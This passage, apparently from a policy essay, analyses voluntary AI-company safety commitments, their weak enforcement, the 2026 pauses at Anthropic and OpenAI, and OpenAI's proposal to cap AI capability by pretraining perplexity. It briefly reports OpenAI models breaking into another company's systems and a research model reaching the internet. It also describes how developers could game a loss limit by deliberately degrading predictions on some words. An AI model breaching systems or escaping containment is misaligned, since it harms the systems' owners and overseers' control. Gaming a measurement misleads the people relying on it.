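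Wang and colleagues also criticise the White House for creating no way to monitor the commitments. They recommend that companies report what they have done to keep each promise within, for example, six months of making it. These reports would help outsiders predict which commitments will be removed, because they would learn which promises a company was already struggling to keep.

### Inspection and penalties

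In the table, only the nuclear operators' institute combined regular inspection with a serious penalty for leaving, and its standards held. One case is not much evidence, but research on other voluntary programmes adds to it.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when plants that had promised to police themselves did so. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

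This suggests that inspection is better at holding a company to a promise it made willingly. A company that makes a promise to avoid punishment may do only the minimum needed to avoid it. The finding is also some reason for caution about the six companies that signed the White House accord in 2026, although nobody had formally threatened them with sanctions.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. They distinguished programmes by how many of three tools each used: outside audits, publication of the results, and sanctions. ISO 14001 used only outside audits. Even so, among more than 3,000 American facilities, certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones.

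Responsible Care later required similar certification, and researchers found no measurable benefit. One likely reason is that facilities chose ISO 14001, whereas the chemical association required certification of every member. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this choice, but such corrections are never perfect. Audits may do much more for companies that want to improve than for those that don't.

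AI companies' arrangements are weak by these standards. Even METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic, could not publish most of its best evidence or impose a penalty.

### Why companies paused without a promise

Anthropic withdrew its duty to pause in February 2026 and announced costly delays in November. OpenAI paused some of its work several times that year, including in September, when its framework did not clearly require a pause. Someone considering only cost and competition would have predicted the opposite.

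Incidents explain much of OpenAI's conduct. Its models had broken into another company's systems, and a research model later reached the internet, so continuing as before would have risked another breach and perhaps new laws. No incident preceded Anthropic's delays, but state officials and the White House were paying more attention to AI by then, and the company's models were approaching abilities that worried it.

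A company also gives up less by pausing voluntarily than by committing to pause, because it chooses when to start, how much work to stop, and when to resume. Neither company agreed to wait for years. Removing a commitment therefore makes a future pause depend on the judgement of whoever runs the company at the time, but it does not predict that the company will behave recklessly.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

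A rule that all the leading companies followed would remove much of the competitive pressure. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for the option of a pause. But the Future of Life Institute noted that all three wanted companies in several countries, including China, to pause at the same time on verifiable terms, and none offered to pause first.

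OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delays. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

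OpenAI suggested measuring progress with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it always gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, the same as choosing at random among eight words. If that probability rises to one in four, perplexity falls to 4. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

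Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores a few days earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The proposal is more credible because OpenAI gave something up before anyone else had agreed.

Anthropic replied within a week. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that loss takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. They scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability but had roughly the same pretraining loss, so a limit on pretraining loss that allowed GPT-4o would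 have allowed o3 as well.

A limit on loss would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Presumably a developer could let its model predict words containing that letter badly, which would worsen its official score while losing almost no useful ability. They still think a limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

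Other measures could fill some of the gaps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures relate more directly to the dangers that worry both companies, but they are harder to compare between the two.

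The larger difficulty is enforcement. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh for an opening offer that included real data, but it would be fair if the companies went no further.

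As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each company would adopt the common limits individually. The banks' climate alliance worked in much the same way because of antitrust law, and it could not demand much of its members. AI companies would probably need a law, or at least clear permission from competition authorities, before they could punish one another for breaking a limit.

### Warning signs in the next revision

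OpenAI has promised to revise its framework, and the other companies amend theirs often enough to test these ideas soon. A clause is more likely to go if one or more of the following is true:

- It is about to apply for the first time. Anthropic's requirement for outside review may apply to the risk report due by February 2027.
- An audit or a new law is about to make it enforceable. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so readers should save copies of the frameworks before then.
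- The company has recently missed it or argued about what it means. At OpenAI, this applies to the safeguards against misalignment for models rated High in cybersecurity, and to the instruction to "halt further development" at Critical.
- A new sentence makes it depend on what rivals do, or sends the reader to another policy that cannot block a release.
- It appears in the company's voluntary framework but not in the document the company wrote for regulators.

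To test this list, a reader would need to write down the predictions before the revision appears, and also name some clauses that show none of the signs. If companies remove those clauses just as often, the signs don't predict removal.
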